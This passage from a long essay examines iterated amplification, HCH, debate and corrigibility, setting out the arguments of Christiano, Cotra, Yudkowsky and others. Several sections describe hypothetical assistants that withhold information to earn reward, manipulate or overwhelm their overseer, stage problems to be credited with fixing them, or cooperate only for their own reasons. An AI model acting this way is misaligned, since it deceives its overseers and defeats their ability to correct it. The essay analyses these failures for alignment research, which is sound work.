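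Reachability means only that a path exists, and developers may not find it. Chris Leong pointed out in a comment on the post that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one. The path to C might then run through a policy that developers would have no reason to choose.

### A secret in one person's head

Christiano's clearest example of a limit on delegation is a random function, f, stored in the overseer's brain. It assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn the value for a string is to read the whole string to the overseer at one bit per second. If a round of amplification lasts a day, or 86,400 seconds, nobody can find the value of f for a string of 86,401 bits.

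Delegation could get around this limit if f had a suitable structure. For example, if f indicated whether a string contains an odd number of ones, one copy could count the ones in the first half, another could count those in the second, and the overseer could add the results. But a random function's values on the two halves give no information about its value on the whole string. In a day, the overseer and assistants together can use only f's values on shorter strings, so the amplified system has no information about its values on longer ones. Every later round starts with the same limitation.

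How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is noise, nobody needs it. If f contains facts about the overseer's values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because an assistant could still understand that people want to avoid terrible outcomes and stay in control. He worries most about the case where f encodes how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it might lose out to one that has it.

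Tacit skills may be a milder case of the same problem. They aren't random, so a model might be able to learn them from examples even if nobody can divide them into steps.

### A textbook that none of its authors understands

The textbook on general relativity is harder to classify, because nobody has proved that authors who have one day each and don't know calculus couldn't write it. Christiano points out that if no author can learn the theory in a day, the understanding would have to be spread over many of them, and they would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

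Some of this work looks feasible. A person can learn a rule of calculus in a few minutes and apply it without knowing what it is for. *AI safety via debate* gives an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Suppose the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. A reader who understands none of these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand.

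A very good textbook also needs more than valid steps. Someone has to decide what to explain first, and notice when a simplification on page 20 will confuse the reader on page 300. An author would probably need a view of the whole theory to do this. Strong HCH would help somewhat, because an author working on page 300 could question the author of page 20.

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader asked Christiano what HCH could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person to think. Christiano guessed that getting from no calculus to general relativity was "in the ballpark", at least if the members could use references. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic than he was.

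A tree of that size contains 1,111,111,111 days of work, or more than four million years at 250 working days a year. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked how people at each level would spend their day. Christiano didn't answer in the thread. Until somebody answers, the size of the tree is weak evidence, because a billion days of work would be wasted if nobody knew what to ask for.

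### Is there a threshold of general ability?

Cotra makes a more sweeping assumption in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. She supposes that a person above some threshold of general ability can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, though the person may need unlimited time and memory, as well as assistants of similar intelligence. She also assumes that at least some human experts are above the threshold.

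Christiano treats this as an open question in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He writes that how far amplification and debate can go seems to depend on whether a large enough team of people could work through reasoning of any complexity, or whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding.

An analogy with computers supports the idea of a threshold. A pocket calculator can't run a chess program, but any computer with enough memory and a few basic instructions can run every program that a faster computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also follow any program by hand. But this shows only that people could carry out any method they were given, while Cotra's assumption requires them to find the method too.

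Alex Zhu offers an argument about finding methods in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu suggests that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. Someone with an IQ of 160 might need 100 years to make the progress that this person makes in one. If the same ratio holds between 160 and 140, and again between 140 and 120, a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

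2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

This would take only seven more rounds of amplification than the tree with 556 years of work, if distillation lost nothing and the work could be divided. Two billion working years is about four trillion hour-long steps, which would fit into a tree with ten subquestions per person and 13 levels below the top. The smaller tree has six levels below the top, and each round of amplification adds one.

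The argument depends on every ratio being finite. If the proof needs an idea that a person with an IQ of 140 would never have, more time won't help, and the argument fails at that step. Zhu's numbers are illustrations, and no experiment comes close to testing them.

Cotra's assumption is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it allows unlimited time. Anyone who can check a proof could find one by going through every possible text in order. For a proof of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ candidates. The assumption is true for problems whose solutions people can check, but amplification might still need an impractical amount of computation to solve them. Exhaustive search doesn't work even in theory for problems whose solutions people can't recognise, such as choosing the best transit plan.

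### Many short lives or one long one

Supporters of amplification often describe HCH as a way to get the benefits of one person thinking for a very long time. In a comment on *Capability amplification*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, wrote that he was fairly optimistic that a person thinking for that long could outperform humans by today's standards. He added that amplification must do this in a particular structured way, which is a stronger requirement.

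Cotra has illustrated the idea with someone choosing where to buy a house. The buyer might have hundreds of cities to consider, each with dozens of neighbourhoods that differ in dozens of ways, such as safety and price. She could study them all herself if she had enough time. With enough clones, she could instead have each one study one feature of one neighbourhood, have others combine the findings for each neighbourhood, and then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

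Wentworth objects that HCH is more like an infinite bureaucracy than a person thinking for a long time. Each member thinks only briefly, and the total amount of thinking is large only because there are so many members. He sees no reason to expect the bureaucracy and the person to give similar results unless the problem can be divided.

The house example favours the clones because the buyer knows from the start what to look for. Someone who spent years visiting neighbourhoods herself would learn from the visits. After the tenth, she might realise that she cares about noise more than price, and she would judge the rest differently. A clone who studies only one neighbourhood doesn't gain that experience. Later clones could benefit from what earlier clones learned only if somebody wrote it down, and some of it may be hard to put into words.

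Copies could imitate one long life by working in sequence, each leaving notes for the next. How well this works depends on how much of a person's progress fits into the notes. In Ought's relay of programmers, 41 people in a row failed to find a mistake in the code. This shows that important things can get lost, although each person had only ten minutes.

Christiano has said that the comparison with one long life is what he has in mind if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will. He also points out that it is unclear what it would mean for a human to think for 10,000 years, since nobody has lived that long, and that such a person's values might not survive. Shah thinks the comparison doesn't have to be exact, because for alignment it would be enough if a large team of non-experts could do as well as an expert.

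### What complexity theory says

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the question gets longer. Irving and colleagues used these classes to study how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They also assumed the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible argument.

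The judge alone can solve the problems in P, which a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. If one AI proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the pair can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Each additional round of objection and reply can extend the range of solvable problems. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

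Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a problem. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She also has to say how many are below 500,000. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then has to divide that half and give a count for each part. After at most 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

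A debate of 200 rounds would be enough for numbers of up to 200 binary digits. But the debaters have to know the correct counts, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) steps. The result therefore shows what a judge could settle with the help of debaters who had unlimited computing power, but it does not show whether anyone could build such debaters.

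Evan Hubinger applied the same approach to HCH in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). He also modeled the human as a polynomial-time algorithm and assumed that training produces a model optimal for its objective. EXP contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the question.

His proof relies on the fact that a simple computer changes its memory in only one place at a time. The computation can be pictured as a grid in which each row shows the memory one step later than the row above. A square's contents depend only on a few nearby squares in the previous row. To find the contents of a square in row 1,000,000, a person asks copies about two or three squares in row 999,999, then applies the computer's rule to their answers. The questions stay short because even very large row numbers take few digits to write. Row numbers for a computation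 of 2²⁰⁰ steps need at most 61. A literal tree of people would be impractical, since if each asked two questions, there would be over a trillion copies after 40 levels.

With references, members no longer need to fit a description of the computer's memory into their messages. Strong HCH can therefore simulate any program that is guaranteed to finish, so it can solve every problem in the class R. Critics of meta-execution see this ability to run any program as a security weakness.

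| System | Class it can reach | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| A model that imitates the human | P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | A computer can solve them with polynomial memory, in any amount of time |
| Weak HCH | EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time |
| Debate in which one side can question a separate copy of the other | NEXP | A computer can check a "yes" answer in exponential time, given a proof |
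| Strong HCH | R | Some program is certain to answer them eventually |

Each class contains all the ones above it. The results for HCH are minimums, so further proofs could move weak HCH down the table, as happened when Hubinger replaced his earlier result of PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose that answering a question takes a circuit of a billion simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he claims is wrong. The judge needs about 30 bits to read which operation Bob means, and three more to read its result and its two inputs. In general, a circuit of size s requires the judge to read at most

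log₂(s) + 3

bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

This proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, which removes the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the dispute about the 600-digit number, an all-powerful opponent would find the factors and point to the false assertion, but a real opponent can't. The judge might therefore get the wrong answer, even if the debate requires very little reading.

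### What the proofs assume about people

A polynomial-time algorithm is a poor model of a person. Multiplying a list of numbers takes polynomial time, but nobody could multiply a trillion numbers by hand. People can also solve small examples of problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as questions get longer, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention.

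The human in these proofs also follows a procedure that fits the problem and never makes a mistake. In Hubinger's proof, the human already knows a program that would solve the problem and only has to help run it. She doesn't have to work out what to do, which is the step that makes the relativity textbook difficult. The problems in these proofs also have exact definitions, and nobody has an exact definition of a very good textbook.

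Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only", but take them as a sign that, at least in theory, the judge's limited abilities need not limit what debate can achieve. They suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, the main limit is the power of the AI models, much as Cotra suggests for general ability. They don't know whether people are above that threshold. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and someone who can follow three statements at a time may lose track of a debate with a hundred.

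Irving and colleagues propose finding out by having people debate each other in front of judges who know less than the debaters. They think that if people can't judge some kinds of question, a lot will depend on how the debates fail. A judge who admits to not knowing the answer does little harm, but they warn that a debater who deceives the judge could be disastrous.

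## What must the human-plus-AI system preserve to stay aligned?

The proofs about debate and HCH assume cooperative people and copies. Real assistants are trained models, and if they stop trying to do what the overseer wants, further rounds of amplification only make them better at pursuing other goals.

Supporters of amplification use an argument by induction to explain why this shouldn't happen. Such an argument shows that a claim is true of the first item in a sequence, and that whenever it is true of one item it is also true of the next. Cotra's version in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* comes down to three premises:

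1. The first assistant, A₁, is aligned.
2. If an assistant Aₙ is aligned, Amplify(H, Aₙ) is aligned.
3. If Amplify(H, Aₙ) is aligned, so is Aₙ₊₁, the assistant that developers train to reproduce its work.

If all three premises are true, A₂ is aligned, so A₃ is too, and so on for every later assistant. Cotra supports the second premise by noting that each copy still makes its own decisions as a human personal assistant would, but she claims only that this lets us "hope" the combination is aligned. The induction also requires the premises to hold in every round, not just in most of them. If each combining step and each training step has an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all twenty steps in ten rounds preserve it is only about 36%.

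The first premise is the easiest to satisfy. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu suggests starting with a question-answering system that has so little time to think that it can't do anything dangerous without the overseer noticing.

The second premise combines four conditions. The assistants must try to help and accept correction. Combining the assistants must not add any optimisation that the human didn't choose. The overseer must be able to learn what the assistants know. The assistants must not manipulate or overwhelm the overseer. Suppose Cotra's client earns $5,000 a month and spends $5,400, and the overseer, H, asks a copy to balance the client's budget.

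### Assistants that accept correction

An aligned copy can still forget the client's annual tax bill, and it may have to guess whether she would rather give up her gym or her restaurant meals. A long chain of delegation contains many such guesses, and Zhu concedes that after 100 layers, the last assistant could by default have an extremely distorted idea of what the client cares about.

Christiano therefore wants each round to preserve corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and fix mistakes, keeps them informed, leaves them in control of their resources, and continues to do all of this. He gives two reasons to expect corrigibility to last.

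Corrigibility, the disposition to stay honest with people and under their control, should be easy to learn. A copy of the assistant needs only a rough model of people to predict that the client doesn't want it to lie to her, or that the person directing it wants it to stop when told to. Christiano thinks recognising whether a plan would mislead someone is much easier than coming up with the deception, and that models should get better at recognising deception as they become more capable.

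Corrigible assistants should also tend to become more corrigible. A copy that knows only roughly what H wants can still work out that H would want it to know more precisely, so it asks about the gym. If it helps build the next assistant, it tries to give that assistant H's preferences instead of its own. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction. He compares the system to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drifts back to the middle after a misstep, whereas someone on a balance beam would fall off.

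Correcting some of the distortion in each round could keep it from growing indefinitely. Suppose each round adds one unit of distortion. Without correction, ten rounds add ten units. If each round first removes half of the existing distortion, the total goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never exceeds 2. In general, if each round removes a fraction c of the existing distortion and then adds d, the distortion levels off at d/c. The assistants must still be willing to accept correction when distortion reaches that level.

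That willingness depends on why the copies accept correction. A copy might have its own view of the client's long-term interests and cooperate only because cooperation serves those interests. If it wrongly believes that she wants to retire early above all else, it has a reason to hide a cut to her restaurant budget that H would reverse. Christiano warns that when an AI is corrigible only for this kind of reason, even a slight difference in values makes it and its overseer adversaries. He prefers an agent that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include wanting to be able to correct it.

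Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of Christiano's main critics, doubts that people should rely on corrigibility they can't formalise and check. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then do something extreme when it becomes more intelligent and applies the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it looks up and reinterprets. Other critics point out that nobody can reliably measure corrigibility, because it depends partly on why the AI acted as it did. Training might therefore reward behaviour that only looks corrigible.

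The ravine analogy is not a proof. Christiano grants that learned corrigibility can fail on unusual inputs and can't protect itself against such failures. According to Zhu, Christiano would be far more pessimistic about his whole approach if it turned out that AI systems can't learn corrigibility safely or that it doesn't last.

### Optimisation that nobody chose

Optimisation here means searching for whatever scores highest on some measure. H can accidentally start such a search by dividing a question badly. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders gives the example of an overseer who splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Saunders argues that this division isn't corrigible, though it looks sensible, because it produces an action optimised for an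 approximate model of the user.

In the budget example, one copy might report that the client values travel, good food and paying off her mortgage, but leave out her health, which she never mentions. A second copy compares ten thousand budgets against this list and picks the best match, which closes the gap by cancelling her $400 health insurance. Both copies did what H asked, but H wanted a reasonable budget and got the one that most exploits the omission.

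In a 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that combining copies can avoid this because misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures and doesn't "magically" happen when a system gets bigger. His plan is to build weak agents that contain no problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. For instance, H could ask for three ordinary ways to save $400 and let the client choose.

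In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky questions whether such cautious combinations can become very capable. He also argues that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. If the agents gain their ability by running a powerful search for whatever they approve of, he expects the search to find ways to hack them. Christiano agrees that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if ability can grow without such optimisation. He thinks they mainly disagree about how well people can divide thinking into parts, which he hoped to settle with experiments on simple tasks.

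### Learning what the assistants know

Suppose the copy refinances the client's car loan, which lowers her payments by $400 a month. While reading the contract, it works out that the interest rate will jump after a year. Its report contains nothing false but doesn't mention the increase. H sees a balanced budget and approves it.

Christiano calls the task of preventing this "informed oversight". The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that produces an action y and receives a reward B(y) from its overseer, B, while the action's real value is U(y). The reward works if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) from A's point of view, which roughly means that A can't predict where the overseer's estimate is wrong. The copy can predict that H will overrate the new loan, so it can earn more reward by doing worse work. Being cleverer than the copy in general doesn't help H if H hasn't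 worked out this particular fact.

H could require an explanation along with every action. Zhu compares this to a boss who questions an employee closely about a report and punishes vague answers. He thinks honesty would probably be the easiest way to earn a good rating, because invented explanations tend not to add up, but he says this isn't guaranteed. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that if a bonus for informative explanations is simply added to the reward for the action, the copy can still score higher by withholding information. Suppose H would rate a new loan 8 out of 10 without knowing the interest rate and 3 after learning it, and a good explanation earns 2 extra points. The copy gets 8 points if it leaves out the interest rate and 5 if it includes it.

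The problem also arises without a human-written report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what security cameras will show. People use it to choose actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some actions would tamper with the cameras, and the model may contain information about the tampering that the predicted footage doesn't show.

Christiano tried to define what an adequately informed overseer would be in *Towards formalizing universality*. A system is universal, in his sense, if it is better informed than any simpler computation it has to oversee. To make this precise, he introduces a third party, a judge, with expectations E. Let E₁ stand for the combined system's expectations and E₂ for those that someone could reasonably attribute to the copy. Then the combined system *dominates* the copy if

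E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. Whatever the judge learns about them, her best guess at X is whatever she expects the combined system's estimate to be.

For example, X could be the client's savings at the end of next year. The combined system's estimate is $4,000, while the copy's calculations imply $1,000 because they include the higher interest rate. If hearing the $1,000 figure would make the judge lower her estimate, the copy has worked out something that the combined system missed. A universal system would miss nothing of this kind for any copy or any question, although Christiano lets it use more computation to oversee a more complex assistant.

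The definition is hard to meet, and meeting it would rule out many tricks. If a copy proposed a computer with a backdoor for attackers, and the judge had reason to think the backdoor would work, a universal overseer would know about it too. The copy might still get lucky by relying on an assumption that the overseer considered silly. Christiano accepts this because the aim is to remove any reason to expect the copy to succeed.

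He is most hopeful about assistants whose reasoning people can follow. If a copy deduces the client's future savings from a few rules, the overseer can check those rules against the copy's training data. He considers a harder case, a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule, then reading the forecast from one corner. The other numbers may represent accurate beliefs about the economy, but they are unlabeled. The overseer would have to work out what each one means, which might be much harder than running the program.

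A commenter raised a more basic objection, that nobody can deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without making assumptions about how irrational it is. Christiano tries to avoid choosing one interpretation by requiring the overseer to beat every reasonable one, but he admits that "reasonable" is the vaguest part of his definition. He also thinks that none of the practical systems he lists, which include versions of debate and HCH, is plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

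### An overseer under pressure

An overseer who could learn everything relevant might still draw the wrong conclusion. Zhu worries that an assistant could manipulate its overseer by accident, through a series of steps that each seem acceptable but together lead to a terrible conclusion. His extreme example is an assistant that persuades someone to become a suicide bomber. In the same way, the budget copy might convince H that the client should sell her house.

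Zhu calls this potentially severe but not fatal to the approach. He argues that a very capable human assistant could have the same effect, and that more rational people are open to fewer wrong conclusions. Deliberate manipulation should be harder, because H's existing assistants should be able to spot a new assistant's tricks. Each round is "two steps forward" and "one step back", so the combined system is much more capable than the new assistant it trains.

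The comparison with a human assistant now looks too reassuring. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes the paper's conclusion that training humans "does not appear to close that gap".

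Training failed to close the gap in how well people persuade, but these results don't show whether it could help people resist persuasion. Persuading someone to donate is also different from getting a careful overseer to approve a harmful plan, especially if the overseer can ask other copies of the AI to check it. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues give good reason not to rely on an unaided person's judgement as the final safeguard.

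Developers could protect H by limiting what H reads. Saunders distinguishes a high-bandwidth overseer, who can spend between 15 minutes and a day reading whatever seems relevant, from a low-bandwidth one, who sees only short messages from a limited set. Christiano guesses that the safe limit lies between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ possible inputs, which Saunders calculates would allow messages of about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. A 10-word limit would exclude most persuasive speeches, but it would also exclude useful documents such as a car loan contract.

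Low-bandwidth oversight provides this protection by limiting how the human can reason. Saunders points out that if the set of messages is finite, developers could replace the human with a table of recorded responses. The designers would also have to write out much of the common-sense reasoning that people do when they see a whole problem. A high-bandwidth overseer can still reason that way, but an argument that corrupts one copy can spread from it to the others.

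H can also lose control without being persuaded of anything. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described his "default picture" of failure, in which a rich person gives instructions to subordinates but nothing ever happens, and they can't find out what is going on or whom to hold accountable. In the budget example, H might receive 500 pages of accurate notes about the client's spending and miss the interest rate on page 412.

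The remedy is to let other assistants do most of the inspection and bring H only what matters. Zhu argues that H can trust their judgement because they are aligned. This fits an argument by induction, which assumes that the current assistants are aligned in order to show that the next one will be. But it makes the fourth condition depend on the first. If the assistants that choose what H sees have already become misaligned, H has little chance of noticing, and Christiano adds that people may by then have no comparable alternative to delegating to them.

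### Training an imperfect copy

Even if all four conditions hold, developers still have to train the next assistant, which is the subject of the third premise. Yudkowsky finds the idea of exact imitation exciting, because an AI that imitated a good person exactly would be exactly as well aligned as that person. He doubts that developers could get close enough, and thinks a lot depends on how the copy falls short. He considers three kinds of imperfection:

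- The copy behaves just like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. Yudkowsky would consider this fairly safe.
- The copy's outputs are numerically close to the human's. An adversary could do great harm within a small numerical difference, so he expects safety to disappear quickly.
- A human examiner can't tell the copy from a person. This gives no protection against anything the examiner can't detect.

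He also argues that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a program that beats a famous Go player is easier than building one whose games an expert would mistake for that player's. A system that could imitate people exactly would have to be extremely capable, and developers would need to align it before they could use it to begin amplification.

Without exact imitation, developers run into what Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose they ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program works, but checking that the AI designed it only to solve the cube is much harder. The program might also vary the computer's memory activity in a way that sends out mobile phone signals. Similarly, H can add up the client's new budget in a minute, but would need far longer to find out whether the copy also chose each item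 to steer the client towards a particular bank.

Christiano agrees that exact imitation isn't plausible and doesn't rely on it. He proposes two steps for dealing with X-and-only-X. First, a more capable overseer should be able to use informed oversight to tell when an action has an undesirable side effect that some optimisation produced. To give the overseer enough insight, developers might let the assistant share its weights (the numbers it learns in training) with a model that explains its actions. Second, developers should look for situations where the assistant is especially likely to behave badly, prove that it won't behave badly, or understand its internal workings well enough to see why it won't.

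An assistant trained this way could make many mistakes, as long as it contained no problematic optimisation. Christiano thinks both steps are hard but sees no strong reason for pessimism. He told Yudkowsky he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either turned out to be impossible.

Christiano had already given up on one way of carrying out the second step. The idea was to train perhaps a million varied models to predict human behaviour, expecting at least one to be faithful, and to test them against real people whenever their predictions differed. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times as much computation as training one model. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would be fatal and said that even a tenfold slowdown probably would be. By 2018 he had more hope of verifying models and making their workings transparent.

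Imitation also contributes less to alignment than the induction suggests. Zhu writes that imitation mostly gets a new assistant started, and that most of the assurance of alignment comes from rewarding the assistant for actions the combined system approves of and questioning it about its reasons. One commenter on Cotra's post considered the imitation-based version safe and the reward-based version unsafe.

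Another asked whether an assistant that earns rewards for reasonable choices would create situations in which its choices look especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a threat in order to be seen defeating it. The budget copy might let the client's account go overdrawn and then rescue it. A reply suggested rewarding each change in how good the situation seems to a human. If V(s) is the human's rating of situation s, the copy gets V(s₁) − V(s₀) for moving from s₀ to s₁. It then loses as much by causing the overdraft as it gains by fixing it. But when the copy adds up its rewards over T steps, the intermediate ratings cancel:

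(V(s₁) − V(s₀)) + (V(s₂) − V(s₁)) + … = V(s_T) − V(s₀).

The copy therefore has an incentive to make the final situation look as good as possible. Training that creates this incentive is the broad kind Cotra wanted to avoid. A defender of the method replied that this is acceptable over short periods, when the copy has little time to arrange anything.

### Which failures can the system survive?

The assistants need to be competent only on average, because other copies can often correct an honest mistake. But a copy that works against the person directing it can wait until nobody is checking. Assistants therefore have to be corrigible in every case, at least in the sense that they may misunderstand the person but must never try to deceive or resist them.

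The same goes for optimisation that nobody chose, since the next assistant may learn it and carry it into later rounds. A commenter on Saunders's post distinguished defining a good target for training from hitting it, and thought the crucial thing was to make it very unlikely that training produces a system powerfully pursuing some other target. The commenter gave the example of evolution, which selected for spreading genes and produced humans, who want many other things. The commenter considered this kind of failure the most likely reason that researchers might one day have to conclude that they can't make aligned AI.

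Checking what an assistant knows doesn't have to succeed every time, provided that H can make the assistant expect to lose by hiding things. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If hiding the interest rate earns the copy a reward of g and H discovers it with probability p, the penalty k has to satisfy

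pk > (1 − p)g.

If H catches one in a hundred cases of misbehavior, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the reward for misbehaving undetected. H can then inspect a small random sample, as Zhu proposes, and rely on the threat of punishment to deter misbehavior in the work that isn't inspected.

But p has to be above zero for every kind of forbidden action, because no penalty can discourage an action that H would never recognise. So H can miss most instances of a trick during training, as long as it can recognise every important kind of trick. A large penalty also makes false accusations more harmful. If H wrongly accuses honest copies as often as it catches dishonest ones, copies no longer gain by being honest. A later penalty also doesn't undo the harm if a real client has already signed the loan.

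An overseer who resists manipulation most of the time may not be good enough. If only one argument in a million would fool the overseer, a random argument is almost certainly harmless. But an assistant that tries a million different arguments on a good model of the overseer has about a 63% chance of finding one that fools them.

### What a sceptic keeps

A March 2026 post for sceptics of iterated amplification tried to save one part of Christiano's programme, the approval-directed agent, while rejecting the rest. Such an agent chooses actions that its overseer would approve of. If it judges each plan by what the overseer would think of it now, a plan to brainwash the overseer scores badly, because the overseer hasn't yet been brainwashed and would object. An agent that instead sought the highest possible future approval would have a reason to brainwash its overseer.

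The post's author never believed that amplification and distillation could build such an agent. He expects these methods to produce systems too weak to matter much in causing or preventing a disaster from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In the comments, he calls the whole line of research on humans supervising AI this way a dead end.

He looks for an alternative in human psychology. Someone who admires an honest friend may take pride in being honest, and would hate to win that friend's praise by deceiving him, even if the deception were sure to work. The person imagines the friend's disapproval while still considering the plan. The author thinks this suggests that a very intelligent agent could judge its own plans in a similar way, and that developers might one day build such an AI.

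He leaves two problems open. First, an AI considers too many plans for a person to inspect them all, so it would need a learned stand-in for the overseer, which might differ from the overseer in important ways. Second, the stand-in would know only what the overseer knows, so it couldn't judge a plan that relied on physics the overseer had never heard of. Amplification was supposed to solve the second problem by giving H assistants who could explain the physics. It also keeps a real person involved, whose answers can correct the model. By contrast, a commenter on the post could see no feedback that would correct an imagined overseer who approved of the wrong things.

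## Does a system made of aligned assistants stay aligned?

The argument by induction needs Amplify(H, A) to be aligned whenever the assistants are. Yudkowsky thinks this doesn't follow without some further assumption. His argument in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* has three steps:

1. An agent's alignment applies only to what the agent understands.
2. A large system of simple agents may do something so advanced that no agent in it understands what the system is doing.
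3. The system therefore need not inherit the agents' alignment.

An aligned assistant may contribute to harm without knowing it, just as a bank clerk who would never knowingly launder money may still process a transfer that launders it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. The answers make sense to Chinese speakers, although the person understands neither the messages nor the replies. Searle used the example to deny that such a system understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand it, and that if the room ordered food in a restaurant, the person inside would have no influence over the choice.

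The second step is more open to dispute, but Yudkowsky took it partly from Christiano. When Yudkowsky asked what a large team of small agents would look like before distillation, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, with nobody having any idea of the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Critics of meta-execution worry that an attacker could make such a system run a harmful program, but Yudkowsky's argument applies even without an attacker.

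### People who can learn only algebra in a day

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that Christiano's kind of system couldn't do. Yudkowsky imagined copies of an agent that start out knowing only arithmetic, can master algebra by the end of the day, and then stop. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that accounts for how the slope of the error changes without writing out the full table of those changes (the Hessian). For a network with a million weights, that table would have a trillion entries.

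He chose the example because it has no everyday equivalent. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design, and he doubted that such a person would come up with one.

Carrying out the method is much easier than inventing it. A worker who subtracts 6.000 from 6.006 and divides by 0.001 gets 6. If the figures are slopes of a network's error at settings 0.001 apart, the worker has found how fast the slope is changing. For a network with a million weights, the worker would do the same with two lists of a million slopes, and nobody would need the table with a trillion entries.

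The worker needs only arithmetic to do this, but can't tell whether the network will detect tumours or write scam emails. Permission to break the rules for a good cause wouldn't help, because the worker doesn't know which changes would do good.

Somebody or something also has to work out that this subtraction is worth doing. If members of the team understand the method, their alignment can influence how it is used. Yudkowsky suspects that they would instead be running a program cleverer than any of them without understanding it, like a dog trained to operate a computer. He also doubts that weak agents would discover the method. He isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

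Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion in computer science. They call an agent unsafe if it ever runs a program that behaves like some known dangerous one, and conclude that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe together. This could happen if one agent writes programs but never runs them, while another runs whatever it receives but never writes anything. The result rules out a general guarantee that safe agents will be safe together, but it doesn't show that any particular team is unsafe.

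### Where would the misalignment come from?

Christiano replies that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. He doesn't claim that a system inherits alignment from its parts, but he asks what would push it towards a harmful goal. If a worker subtracts wrongly, the network trains badly, but the mistake doesn't serve anybody's purpose. A system becomes dangerous in the way Yudkowsky fears when something in it searches for results that people don't want.

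Christiano's plan depends on combining agents without adding such a search, and he concedes that if aligned agents carry one out anyway, "we're back to square one". The algebra example shows how easily this could happen. Hessian-free optimisation searches for the settings that score best on some measure of error, so the workers would be carrying out a search whose target they can't see. If someone chose the wrong measure, the result would be harmful even if every worker worked honestly.

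Christiano has named several possible sources of bad pressure. People may optimise deliberately to keep up with competitors. Ideas may spread from worker to worker because they are good at spreading. A worker may begin to pursue a goal of its own. He has said he is still struggling with these problems, though he believes there are plausible ways to deal with them.

The experiments he hoped for couldn't include this example, because inventing a new algorithm was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Current language models are much more capable, but they are poor subjects for this test because every copy already knows calculus.

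### Judging a task without its context

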